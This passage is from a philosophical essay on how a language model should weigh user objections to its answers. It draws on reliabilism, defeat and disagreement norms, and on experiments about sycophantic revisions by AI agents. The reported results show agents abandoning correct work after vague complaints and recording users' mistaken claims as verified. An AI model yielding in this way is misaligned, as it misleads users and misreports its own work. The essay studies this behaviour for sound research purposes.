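- A faulty configuration on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to words that did not belong. An English answer might suddenly contain a Thai word, or a piece of code an obvious error.
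- A change to the code that selects words exposed a bug that could remove the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

Suppose the third bug had occurred when a user asked about Curie. The model might have given "1911" a probability of 0.9, but the bug could have removed it and left "1903" as the answer. As with the temperature setting, the activations behind the word would contain no trace of the fault. The model would, however, process "1903" when it produced the next word. It might then recognise the date as wrong and correct it, and Anthropic reports that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. With a less familiar date, it might not notice the error. Even if it did correct itself, it would have detected only the wrong answer, not the server fault that caused it.

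The routing error would have been harder to escape by reconsidering, because once a faulty server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-up messages too. A model that checked its answer after an objection would probably have done so under the same impairment, which could have distorted the check as well.

Christensen gives an example of a person in this position. The person is in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, and there is a 50% chance that he received the drug rather than a placebo. He should be far less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem, however clear-headed he feels. Everyone else can ignore the pill when they consider the problem, because it casts doubt only on his reasoning.

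A model that knew about serving faults in general would also have some reason to be less confident, but usually not much. Even if every affected answer were wrong, a confidence of 0.9 should fall only to about 0.89 when faults affect 0.8% of requests. At 16%, it should fall to about 0.76. The model cannot reduce *r* for this kind of fault, and it also cannot tell whether *f* is currently 0.8% or 16%.

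A user who read other people's complaints in late August would have had evidence that Claude's answers had got worse, which Claude itself lacked. Users began reporting worse answers early that month, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations missed the problem, and it began to investigate only in late August, as the reports became more frequent.

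### When the user has the advantage

In Lackey's cases, each person knows herself best. A user who objects to a model's answer still has this advantage. She knows whether she is a historian, is sober, has an encyclopedia open and means what she says. She may also know the model's record better than the model does. A librarian who has checked 200 of its dates and found 30 wrong has evidence that the model lacks. If her own view is highly justified, Lackey's norm could allow her to hold firm.

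Lackey's norm requires the model to know more about its own condition than about the user's, so knowing nothing about the user is not enough to give it the same advantage. If the model cannot rule out any of its own possible faults, *r* is 1. If the two are otherwise equally reliable, the odds are then even, however little the model knows about the user.

The user can tell the model about herself. If she writes that she is a biographer of Curie and quotes the Nobel diploma, she has done what Terence did when he mentioned the twin. Her message contains new evidence about the prize, and the model's information about its own instructions or tools may not explain that evidence away. The model cannot confirm that she is a biographer, but it may be able to look up the diploma.

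Doubts about a user's sincerity can also count against her objection. Some people tell a chatbot that it is wrong just to see what it will do, and a model could have this information about users in general from its training. That would be a reason to give less weight to an objection made without an argument, though the reason would come from information about users and not about the model itself.

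A user's certainty is not a reliable guide either. If she gives 1911 no chance and the model's confidence is 0.9, averaging would lower the model's confidence to 0.45, even if she is certain about everything. Mulligan (2026) argues in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence* that existing conciliatory norms go wrong with people who are sure or almost sure of their opinions. He proposes a Bayesian method, which updates probabilities on the evidence and can account for differences in competence. But a model would still need an estimate of this user's competence.

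### Records written before the objection

A model might make up for some of its missing self-knowledge by writing down, before anyone objects, what it has checked. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this on five of Google's Gemini models working as agents, which carried out multi-step tasks and could often use tools. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately listed its main claims, its confidence in each, and the evidence for each, such as a test its code had passed.

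The agent also received a rule for using the list. If the user objected vaguely to a claim that the agent had given a confidence of at least 0.5, it should keep its work and ask what had failed. If the objection to such a claim was specific, it should investigate and change its work only if it found an error. For claims with lower confidence, it should ask for clarification or fix the part the user had criticised.

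In one experiment, agents judged whether a piece of code met its requirements. When a user complained without naming a failure, agents with no list lost about as much confidence in the requirements the code met as in those it failed. They wrongly changed their verdict on 744 of the 6,074 requirements that the code met, or 12.2%. Agents with both the list and the rule did so on 1 of 6,130, and neither the list nor the rule was enough alone.

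This is a problem for any model that tries to apply Lackey's norm after reading an objection. The norm depends on how justified the model's confidence was before the dispute, but the objection has already changed that confidence, by about the same amount whether or not the work was sound. The list preserves the model's assessment from before the objection.

The near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, though, since an agent that ignored every complaint would also have done well. Bui therefore also tested reports and calculations that sometimes did contain errors. Each of the five models reviewed fifteen correct drafts after mistaken criticism and five flawed drafts after valid criticism. The totals were as follows:

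| Method | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| List written after the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| List without confidence figures | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 |
| Full list written before the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

Agents that wrote the same kind of list after the criticism still spoiled 45% of the correct drafts, compared with 12% for those that wrote it beforehand. Bui's explanation is that agents write a weaker list, one that agrees with the objection, once they have read it. Writing the list first also resembles Christensen's way of respecting Independence, since he could have planned his reasoning before he knew that his friend disagreed. A note that the code passed its tests is a fact about method, much like his remark that he used a calculator.

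It is less clear that the agents were responding to how good their grounds were. The simulated users' mistaken criticism was usually a brief objection with no example of a failure, so an agent could have done well just by resisting vague complaints and investigating detailed ones. A better experiment used hidden tests of the code to determine whether a reviewer's complaint was right, which should make the complaint's wording less of a clue. In the four models tested, the rate at which agents broke working requirements after mistaken complaints fell from 9–21% to 0–9%. The share of tasks they completed correctly rose in three models and fell slightly in the fourth.

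Those agents had tested their code before writing their lists. The method was less dependable when an agent had nothing to check. On a very hard exam that the models took without tools, their evidence notes often contained filler such as "checked manually", and asking for the notes made the models slightly less accurate than asking only for claims and confidence. In a review of financial calculations, smaller models often began with a wrong figure, and their results suffered when they kept it despite a helpful hint.

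A written record can thus replace memory of what the agent did, but it cannot supply grounds that the agent never had. A model that recorded "Jan Nowak was born in Warsaw, confidence 0.9" before a user objected would have preserved a fluent guess, and the rule would then require it to stand by that guess against a vague complaint. A serving fault that affected the answer could also have affected the record. Records can also contain other people's errors. Bui found that agents in longer coding sessions sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later list as though they had verified it.

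## Reliabilist justification and defeat by disagreement

Unlike the guess about Nowak, the answer 1911 may be well supported even though the model has no record of its support. Reliabilists hold that the answer is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the model can tell. If they are right, reliability might justify a model in keeping its answer when its own view of its grounds cannot. But the answer must also stay justified after a user objects.

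### Goldman's account

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, tried to explain what makes a belief justified without using words such as "evidence" or "reason". We call beliefs unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, hunches or hasty generalisation, which often produce false beliefs, and justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true ones. Goldman concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the process's tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. He did not specify exactly how reliable the process must be, but he did not require it to be perfect.

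Even good reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore requires a process that starts from other beliefs to be only conditionally reliable, which means that its results are mostly true when the beliefs it starts from are true. This gives him two rules:

- A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs.
- A belief is justified if it comes from a conditionally reliable process that starts from beliefs which are themselves justified.

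The second rule applies when a model subtracts 1903 from 1911. It also applies to human memory, which preserves an earlier belief. A model may never have had an earlier belief about Curie's prize, but the first rule does not require one. If the model has beliefs and its recalled answers are mostly true, its belief that the year was 1911 is justified.

Goldman considered requiring the believer to believe also that her belief came from a reliable process, and to have formed that second belief reliably. He rejected this partly because, like Alston, he did not want to deny that animals and young children have justified beliefs. He also, with some hesitation, counted only what happens inside the believer as part of the process. For a model, this would exclude the developers' choice of training text, although that choice affects how often the model's recall is right.

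### Norman and Truetemp

Two well-known examples suggest that reliability is not enough for justification. Beddor's *Reasons for Reliabilism* describes the first, which comes from Laurence BonJour. Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to suspect that he has it. It causes him to believe that the president is in New York. BonJour holds that this belief is not justified, even though a reliable process produced it.

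In the second example, from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon has implanted a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp knows nothing about the device and has no idea why he thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer denies that he knows the temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, David Armstrong had earlier compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer. Truetemp's beliefs are reliable in this way, but that doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge.

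A model that recalls 1911 is in much the same position as these two men. It has an answer but no source for it, and may be unable to tell that its answers of this kind are usually right. If Norman's belief is unjustified, the model's may be too.

Reliabilists can agree that Norman's belief is unjustified and explain why. Goldman later suggested that the belief is prima facie justified but defeated. Norman presumably knows that people don't learn where the president is through sudden convictions, and he could have taken this as a reason for doubt. A model may have a similar reason for doubt, since its training text is likely to include reports of chatbots confidently making things up. But the text may also give it some reason to trust its answers about famous people.

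Reliabilists could also argue that Norman's belief seems unjustified only because clairvoyance is strange. If everyone had been clairvoyant since birth, we might treat it like eyesight, which small children trust before they have any evidence that it works. Recall is a model's ordinary way of answering, so the model would be more like the child than like Norman. This reply has some force, but the child soon finds out when her eyes mislead her, whereas a standard model starts each conversation with no record of its mistakes. Truetemp's case also differs from Norman's because someone designed his device to be accurate, as developers try to make models accurate.

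Neither man meets anyone who disagrees with him. Even if Norman's belief is justified at first, it may stop being justified when a friend tells him that the president is in Washington.

### The alternative-reliable-process condition

Goldman recognised this kind of problem in his example of Jones, who has genuine memories of being seven. Jones's parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. He has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, yet these beliefs no longer seem justified. Goldman argues that this is because Jones could and should have used his parents' testimony. Jones would have lost some true beliefs by doing so, but he could not have known that.

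Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have left her without the belief if she had used it as well. He presents this condition and reliable production as jointly sufficient for justification. Later philosophers turned the condition into a full account of defeat, on which a belief is defeated if and only if such a process was available.

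Goldman admits that "available" is vague. He wants it to cover recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, but not gathering new evidence. This restriction answers an objection from Jonathan Kvanvig, who imagined that a competent person disagrees with you about something you know. Asking her and believing her answer would change your mind, but Goldman can reply that this process was not available to you because you had not yet asked her.

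Suppose a user says the answer 1911 is wrong, and the model could have followed the rule "withdraw when challenged". The rule would have led the model to give up 1911, and using it requires no new evidence because the objection is already in the conversation. (Looking up the date would require new evidence, so on this condition a model's failure to search does not defeat its answer.) Whether the objection defeats the answer therefore depends on whether the rule is a reliable process.

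That depends on which answers users challenge. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and withdraws every answer that users challenge. Users challenge 5% of the right answers, and the columns below show the results if they challenge 30% or 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Users challenge 30% of wrong answers | Users challenge 60% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
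| Right answers withdrawn | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers withdrawn | 30 | 60 |
| Share of challenged answers that were right | 60% | 43% |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 92.4% | 95.5% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the rule is harmful overall at the lower challenge rate, because the model gives up 45 right answers to get rid of 30 wrong ones. At the higher rate, it gives up the same 45 but gets rid of 60 wrong ones, so the rule is worth following. The rule breaks even when users are nine times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one, since the model gives nine right answers for every wrong one. For a model that is right 99% of the time, it breaks even when users are 99 times as likely to challenge a wrong answer. If wrong answers do twice as much harm as right ones do good, the rule is worth following at both rates in the table.

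Goldman defines reliability by the beliefs that a process produces, but this rule only removes answers, so it is unclear which of these figures measures its reliability in his sense. One could use the accuracy of the answers that remain, which is above 90% at both rates, but then the rule would look good whenever challenged answers were even slightly less accurate than average. One could instead treat each withdrawal as a judgement that the answer was wrong. Those judgements are correct 40% of the time at the lower rate and 57% at the higher one. The rule is clearly too unreliable at the lower rate to defeat anything, and it is hardly reliable at the higher rate either.

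### Counterexamples to the condition

Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, argues that an available alternative process is neither sufficient nor necessary for defeat. In his example against sufficiency, Harry sees a tree and believes that it is there. Harry is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, when Unger was a sceptic. If Harry thought about it, he would predict that Unger would tell him to suspend judgement about the tree, and he would follow that advice. By Goldman's condition, this ability defeats Harry's belief, even though Harry isn't thinking about Unger and has no good reason to doubt what he sees.

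One could reply that a process that always suspends judgement is not reliable, because it never produces true beliefs. Beddor therefore replaces Unger with the invented Shmunger, who has true beliefs about maths, physics and history and suspends judgement only about trees. Imitating her would usually lead to true beliefs, but being able to imitate her still shouldn't undermine anyone's belief that there is a tree in front of them.

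This problem is worse for a language model than for Harry, because a model can imitate many writers. It could imitate an excellent historian who distrusts every date connected with the Nobel Prizes. If this ability were enough to defeat the model's answer of 1911, that answer would be unjustified even before a user objected.

Beddor argues that defeat doesn't require an available alternative process. In his example, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, later tells him that the department has cancelled the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that he cannot believe anything Victor says, and no amount of reflection would change this. Victor's statement should defeat Clarence's belief that there will be an opening, but no process available to Clarence would have led him to give it up.

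Applied to language models, the condition would favor stubborn models. If developers trained a model so that it could not yield, no objection could defeat its justification for an answer, while a more flexible model would lose its justification for the same answer after the same objection. Beddor has since suggested a repair, on which Clarence may still have a general disposition to believe what people tell him, but his hatred of Victor prevents it from working in this case. A stubborn model might likewise still have a disposition to accept corrections, suppressed by its later training. If a short instruction made it accept corrections again, this would be some evidence that the disposition was still there.

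The condition also gives the wrong result when something discredits an objection. Suppose users' objections are usually right, and this user objects to the answer 1911 but then says she was only testing the model. Her objection should no longer count. But the model could still have followed its generally reliable rule and withdrawn the answer, so Goldman's condition implies that the answer is unjustified.

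Baker-Hytch and Benton raise another difficulty in *Defeatism Defeated*. Sarah tells Jane that the bank opens on Saturdays, and Tom then tells her that the hours have changed. If the alternative process is believing testimony, Jane has already used it by believing Sarah, and it did not lead her to give up her belief. If the process is believing Tom, it may be unreliable, since Tom might be a habitual liar even if Jane has no reason to suspect it. Intuitively, she should still give up her belief. A model has learned most of what it can recall from text that people wrote, so believing people in general would not settle a dispute with a user either. Whether believing this particular user is reliable depends on facts about her that the model may not have.

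### Giving up defeat

Baker-Hytch and Benton think that externalists should stop trying to include defeat in their accounts of knowledge. Ignoring evidence against a belief need not make one's method unreliable, though an externalist might say it does. Suppose someone with normal eyesight sees a red object in good light and ignores a false report that a red lamp is shining on it. Her eyes work as well as before, and looking at things in good light while ignoring false reports about the light is about as reliable as just looking at them.

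They also reject a proposal that John Hawthorne has considered. Suppose you get a correct answer from a working calculator, and then someone falsely tells you that it is faulty. On this proposal, your belief is no longer safe, because you could have had the same experience with a faulty calculator. But the proposal gives a lot of weight to how similar two situations seem. A brain in a vat could have all your current experiences, so the same reasoning might imply that you know almost nothing about the world around you.

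According to Baker-Hytch and Benton, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that people can often keep their knowledge when they ignore misleading evidence. On her view they are still unreasonable, because the disposition behind their belief is a bad habit that will cost them knowledge in the long run. Baker-Hytch and Benton try to explain this unreasonableness with the norm that one ought to believe only what one knows.

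If they are right, a model that knows that the date is 1911 can still know it after a user objects. Hawthorne and Srinivasan's knowledge disagreement norm then implies that the model ought to dismiss the user. But the same would be true after a thousand independent objections, which is hard to accept for the reasons that led Kelly to change his mind about the mathematician. Their argument also concerns misleading evidence against something one knows, whereas 40% or 57% of the objections in the invented example are correct. A model that ignored them all would keep its wrong answers along with its knowledge.

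### Keeping defeat within reliabilism

*Reasons for Reliabilism* keeps a role for defeat by explaining reasons in terms of reliable processes. Roughly, a person's experience or other mental state is a reason to believe something if she has available a reliable process that tends to produce that belief from that state. The red appearance of the table under a red lamp is a reason to believe that it is red, because people who rely on their eyesight are usually right. A reliable friend's report that the lamp is red is a reason to distrust the appearance. Such reasons can rebut or undercut a belief, and Beddor says they defeat it unless something defeats them in turn.

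This explains why Harry's belief is not defeated. His prediction about Unger would lead him to suspend judgement, but not to believe that there was no tree or that his eyes were misleading him. The account also covers the case of the user who says she was only testing the model, because her second message undercuts the reason her first one provided.

The account gives a plausible result in the invented example. Users' objections are correct only 40% or 57% of the time, so an objection is at best a weak reason to think that the answer is false. But it can be a reason to think that recall is not reliable enough on this question. If justification required 80% accuracy, the model's recall would meet the standard overall, at 90%, but not on challenged questions, at 60% or 43%. So an objection could defeat the model's justification for its answer even when most users who object are mistaken. The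 model should then become less confident in 1911 without concluding that the year was wrong.

The model need not know any of these percentages, but it must have a reliable process that tends to make it doubt its recall when a user objects. This doubt must also depend on the kind of objection, since a user who rejects "2 + 2 = 4" should have little or no effect.

Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, also think that reliabilism can explain defeat. According to Beddor, their theory relies on what a thinker's available processes would probably produce if she used them. He worries that this may bring back problems like Harry's.

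### Doubts a model has and doubts it ought to have

Lackey distinguishes between two kinds of defeater. The first is a doubt or belief that the thinker has, which indicates that another of her beliefs is false or unreliably formed. The second is a proposition that she ought to believe, given her evidence, and that would indicate the same thing if she believed it. In one of her examples, a generally reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice rejects the diagnosis for no good reason, walks out and sees a car accident. She doesn't doubt her eyesight but ought to, so she has a defeater of the second kind for her belief that there was an accident.

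Lackey holds that a doubt of the first kind can defeat a belief even if the doubt itself is unjustified. Graham and Lyons disagree. On their view, if someone has strong evidence for a belief and a brain tumour then causes her to form a conflicting one, she should give up the new belief and keep the old one. Their view is better for models, because on Lackey's view, as on Bergmann's, a groundless doubt prompted by a bare "that's wrong" could defeat a well-supported answer.

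Defeaters of the second kind apply less obviously to a model, because it may be odd to say that a model ought to believe anything, especially if it cannot respond to the evidence. Graham and Lyons avoid this problem. In their example, Edwina phones David to say that it is raining outside, and Fiona then phones to say that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one more than the other. Fiona's call defeats his belief that it is raining because his evidence as a whole no longer supports it, even though he has no duty to believe her and would not be justified in doing so. A user's message could defeat a model's answer in the same way, even if the model ignored the message and had no duties.

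Some philosophers use "normative defeater" differently, for evidence that a person does not have but should have, such as an unread letter under her doormat. A defeater in this sense does require a duty. If a model has a search tool but doesn't use it after an objection, it makes more sense to say that its developers should have made it search than that the model neglected a duty of its own.

### Which process produced the answer?

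The process that produces an answer belongs to many types at once. The process that produced "Warsaw" for Nowak was an instance of recall or guesswork, of answering a question about a chemist, and of answering a question in English. These types can differ in reliability, so a reliabilist has to say which type's reliability determines whether the answer is justified. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

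The 90% figure in the invented example can be an average of very different accuracy rates. Suppose that 900 of the model's 1,000 answers concern well-documented facts, and 882 of those (98%) are right. The other 100 are about obscure people, and only 18 of those are right. The answer about Nowak then comes from a process that is 90% reliable if the type is "answering from the weights", but 18% reliable if it is "answering about obscure people from the weights".

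The choice also affects whether a model should follow the rule "withdraw when challenged". If users challenge 5% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones in both groups, about 89% of the challenged answers on well-documented facts are right, but under 4% of those about obscure people are. Even if users challenge 60% of the wrong answers, about 80% of the challenged answers in the first group are right. When all the answers were pooled, the rule seemed bad at one rate and good at the other. With the groups separated, a model should keep its challenged answers about people like Curie and withdraw those about people like Nowak.

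A process type can be too narrow. Goldman points out that a type with only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. With a language model, the same can be true of a type with many instances. If a model always gives the same answer to exactly the same prompt, the process "answering this prompt" is right every time or wrong every time, so every true answer would be justified, including the lucky one about Nowak. Goldman suggests that the relevant processes should accept beliefs or other inputs with any content, which would rule out "answering questions about Nowak". It is less clear whether this would also rule out "answering questions about obscure people".

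*Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) argues that beliefs with defeaters only appear to be counterexamples to simple reliabilism, because whether they are justified depends on which type of process is relevant. In the invented example, one could say that the relevant type after an objection is "keeping a challenged answer". That type is 60% or 43% reliable, so the answer may lose its justification without a separate condition for defeat.

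This is an attractive way to deal with pushback, but the choice of type is hard to justify. Beddor discusses two popular ways of choosing. One uses everyday classifications such as "seeing" and "remembering", which do not usually mention evidence a person has ignored. The other includes only features that help cause the belief. If a model would have kept its answer whatever the user wrote, the objection did not help cause the answer, so it could not be part of the type. *Reliabilism and Defeat* adds that even if ignored evidence affects which cases count as similar, the belief may still be reliably formed.

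The causal approach is more promising for the Curie and Nowak cases. If researchers could separate recall from guessing inside a model, as Fierro and colleagues suggested, they could measure the reliability of each, and the model would not need access to which one it had used. But the same mechanism might produce both answers. If that mechanism was right 90% of the time, a reliabilist who used this approach would have to accept that the guess about Nowak was as well justified as the answer about Curie, at least until a user objected.

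## Judging a disposition to hold firm instead of a single reply

One can assess how a model responds to objections in general, instead of whether the process behind one answer was reliable. Suppose a model keeps the answer 1911 after a user objects, but only because it keeps every answer. The answer may be well justified, but keeping every answer is a bad way to handle objections. Developers can discover that the model does this by observing its responses to many objections, even if the model has no access to its own grounds.

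### A good belief and a bad disposition

In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) separates the two assessments with an example. Lobelia is in a mountain hut in the Pyrenees, working through real forensic cases. She evaluates the evidence in one case competently and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime. A doctor friend then examines her and tells her she has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while making it seem perfectly fine to them. The doctor is mistaken, since people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude, but Lobelia doesn't know this. She keeps her belief anyway.

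Many philosophers would say that she no longer knows who did it. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks she can still know, because she can see what the evidence shows and nothing is wrong with her faculties. Lasonen-Aarnio also doubts that the warning changes how strongly the forensic evidence points to Penelope, so the belief may stay justified. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, defends the more common view and argues that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's arguments relies on an unjustifiable assumption.

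Lasonen-Aarnio criticises the disposition that Lobelia shows in keeping her belief. To score a disposition, one considers fairly normal cases of the same kind, here those in which an expert tells someone that her reasoning is impaired. One then values the resulting belief in each case and averages the values, giving more weight to the more relevant cases. A disposition is good if it scores at least nearly as well as any feasible alternative, meaning any other disposition that a thinker with that cognitive make-up could have.

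The ideal disposition would be to ignore warnings only when they are mistaken, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that people cannot have it. Climbers check their knots every time for a similar reason. Checking only after making a mistake would be more efficient, but a climber who could tell that she had made one would not need the check. Likewise, to have the ideal disposition, Lobelia would have to be sensitive to errors that she had failed to notice. She can feasibly be disposed to keep her belief whether or not the warning is right, or to suspend judgement either way.

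Suppose such warnings are right 90% of the time, and that the beliefs are false whenever the warnings are right. If knowing scores 1, a false belief scores −2 and suspending judgement scores 0, the disposition to keep the belief scores −1.7 on average, so suspending judgement is better. These values are invented, but Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than knowledge is good, which makes suspending judgement better whenever at least half of the beliefs are false. With a weaker warning, such as one of a 10% chance of hypoxia, keeping the belief might show a good disposition.

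On this account, we can also credit Lena with more than an excuse. She violated the knowledge disagreement norm when she suspended judgement about a date she knew, but she may have shown the best disposition available to her. Someone with an excuse can also have a bad disposition. If Lobelia had grown up among people who taught her that dogmatism was a virtue, she might be blameless but would still be dogmatic.

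In *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible* (2026), Maria Lasonen (who previously published as Lasonen-Aarnio) calls the general view feasibilism and applies it to choices and actions as well as beliefs. Feasibilism recommends the best feasible dispositions "available to beings like us".

The dispositions feasible for a language model may differ from those feasible for beings like us. "Feasible" could also refer either to what a trained model can do or to what its developers could have trained a model to do. If a trained model has no useful sign of its own errors, yielding to credible warnings may be the best it can do, even if its developers might have been able to train a model that did better. This difference seldom matters for people, who have little control over their own cognitive make-up, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to train the next model.

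### The best way to update and the best plan to make

*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) discusses another case of suspected hypoxia. Aisha is flying her plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her dials, gauges and maps support 0.99 confidence in one answer, and she correctly works out that this answer is yes. She then realises that hypoxia is a serious risk at her altitude. She knows that pilots who do this kind of reasoning there reach the right conclusion only half the time. Should her confidence be 0.99, as the gauges support, or 0.5, as the pilots' record suggests?

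Schoenfield's answer depends on whether one evaluates following a plan or making it. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but someone who plans a moon holiday will probably end up moping at home. Similarly, Aisha would do very well if she always had the confidence her gauges support, but if she only plans to have it, she should expect to end up 0.99 confident in the wrong answer half the time.

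The squared penalty for inaccuracy shows how large the difference is. Lower penalties are better:

| Plan | Expected penalty if she follows it perfectly | Expected penalty if she makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in the answer that the gauges support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 in that answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 in each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Although the first plan is the best to follow, it is the worst to make. Schoenfield proves that the last plan is the best to make on any measure by which people expect their own degree of confidence to score best. More generally, if pilots in Aisha's position were right 70% of the time, she should plan to be 70% confident in whatever answer she reached.

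She associates the middle plan with Kelly's total-evidence view. Kelly could object that his view does not recommend a fixed compromise, since it lets thinkers who judged the evidence well keep more confidence than those who did not. But his view would not give Aisha a better plan. If she planned to stay confident only when she had judged the evidence well, she would probably also stay confident when she wrongly thought she had.

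Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, give a simpler example of the same problem. Someone who plans to be fully confident in all truths will probably end up fully confident in some falsehoods by mistake. They argue that planning can still justify ways of updating in some cases where a person's evidence is not transparent to her.

Developers who train a model are choosing a plan in this sense. They might want a model that holds firm exactly when its answer is well supported, but they cannot install that rule directly. They can only reward some replies and see what model results. If their training examples contain many well-supported answers about famous people, the model might defend anything it says about a famous person, including an invented name for Marie Curie's childhood piano teacher. Kelly's norm could therefore be the right standard for judging replies but a poor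 target for training.

Developers have an advantage over Aisha because they can test the trained model before they release it. Schoenfield's expected scores depend on someone's opinions about how a plan will turn out, which may be wrong, while Lasonen-Aarnio's scores depend on how well a disposition actually does in the relevant cases. Testing can bring the developers' expectations closer to Lasonen-Aarnio's scores. Schoenfield's argument also assumes that hypoxia would not prevent Aisha from carrying out the plan to be 0.5 confident. Developers can test the corresponding assumption about a model, since one trained to become less confident after an objection might instead abandon its answer altogether.

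### An agent that overrules its own criticism

Lobelia and Aisha should both take the warning seriously because neither can tell whether it is misleading. Agolli (2026) suggests in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an AI agent might be in a different position. In his example, an agent reads a software library's source code and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of the functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but finds no particular error. The warning happens to be wrong. The agent accepts it in its self-assessment, the process by which it judges whether its conclusions are justified, but continues to believe its conclusion.

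This agent is epistemically akratic in Agolli's sense because it believes a claim while also believing that its present evidence does not justify that belief. *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, by Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, uses a wider definition that also covers someone who does not believe a claim but thinks it irrational not to. Under that definition, a model would be akratic if it stopped believing the answer was 1911 because a user was insistent, while still judging that it ought to believe it.

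A designer could prevent the first kind of akrasia with what Agolli calls the veto, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the agent's self-assessment rejects. But even if akrasia is always irrational, that doesn't show the agent should drop the conclusion. It could also stop being akratic by revising its judgement about its evidence, and on Titelbaum's view it should do this when the warning is misleading. Philosophers who think that misleading higher-order evidence can leave a belief justified may say that neither the conclusion nor the judgement has to change.

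Agolli thinks the best defence of the veto does not depend on who is right about this. If warnings are usually right and the agent cannot tell which ones are wrong, it will do better by always giving up its conclusion than by always keeping it. This is essentially Lasonen-Aarnio's argument about Lobelia, but it requires a stronger premise than hers. She denies that people can perfectly separate misleading warnings from accurate ones. A defender of the veto must also deny that an agent could separate them imperfectly but well enough to do better than by always giving up its conclusion.

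For this to be possible, the agent would need to be sensitive to errors that its self-assessment misses. Agolli calls an agent dissociated when two conditions hold:

- Its process for keeping or abandoning challenged conclusions uses an internal signal that carries information about whether its reasoning was sound.
- Its self-assessment has access neither to that signal nor to evidence of how well the agent's keeping of conclusions tracks sound reasoning.

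He uses "sound reasoning" to mean a competent response to the information at hand. A conclusion is well-founded if sound reasoning produced it, but it can still be false because the information was misleading.

The three-year-old who insists that the cat is under the bed responds to good grounds that she cannot assess. Unlike her, a dissociated agent can assess its grounds, but it does so badly while still responding to them well.

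### A thousand warned cases

To compare policies, Agolli imagines 1,000 cases in which an agent has reached a conclusion and received a warning. In 900 cases the conclusion is ill-founded and the warning is right. In the other 100 the conclusion is well-founded and the warning is misleading. The agent gains one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores zero for giving up a conclusion. The signal is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones.

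| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference: give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconditional retention: keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Signal-guided retention: keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |

Without a signal, the agent should always defer. With one, it does better by keeping 140 conclusions, about 68% of which are well-founded.

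A signal has to be quite good to achieve this. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, and suppose that the agent gains *v* points for each of these that it keeps and loses *w* points for each of the others that it keeps. Following the signal beats deference when the expected gain from the conclusions it keeps exceeds the expected loss:

π × *v* × P(signal if well-founded) > (1 − π) × *w* × P(signal if ill-founded)

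Rearranging this gives the likelihood-ratio condition:

P(signal if well-founded) / P(signal if ill-founded) > (1 − π)*w* / (π*v*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The signal is 19 times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones, so it passes easily.

However, Agolli gives good and bad conclusions equal weight, whereas Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief is worse than a true one is good. If an ill-founded conclusion counts twice as much as a well-founded one, the threshold rises to 18 and signal-guided retention scores only +5. If it counts three times as much, the threshold is 27, signal-guided retention scores −40, and the agent should defer after all.

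The threshold also depends on who gives the warning, and a user who types "that's wrong" is usually much less reliable than Agolli's evaluator. In the earlier invented example, the model was right 90% of the time, but 43% of the challenged answers were right at the higher challenge rate. If right and wrong answers stand in for well-founded and ill-founded conclusions, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is only about 1.3. At the lower rate, 60% were right, so keeping all the challenged answers is better than withdrawing them all, and a signal would be useful mainly for choosing which to withdraw.

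These averages hide a large difference between cases like Curie and cases like Nowak. At the lower challenge rate, fewer than 4% of the challenged answers about obscure people were right. To justify keeping any of them, a signal would have to be about 27 times as likely to occur with a right answer as with a wrong one. As with the generality problem, the verdict depends on which answers we group together.

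### A reliable critic that is wrong where it intervenes

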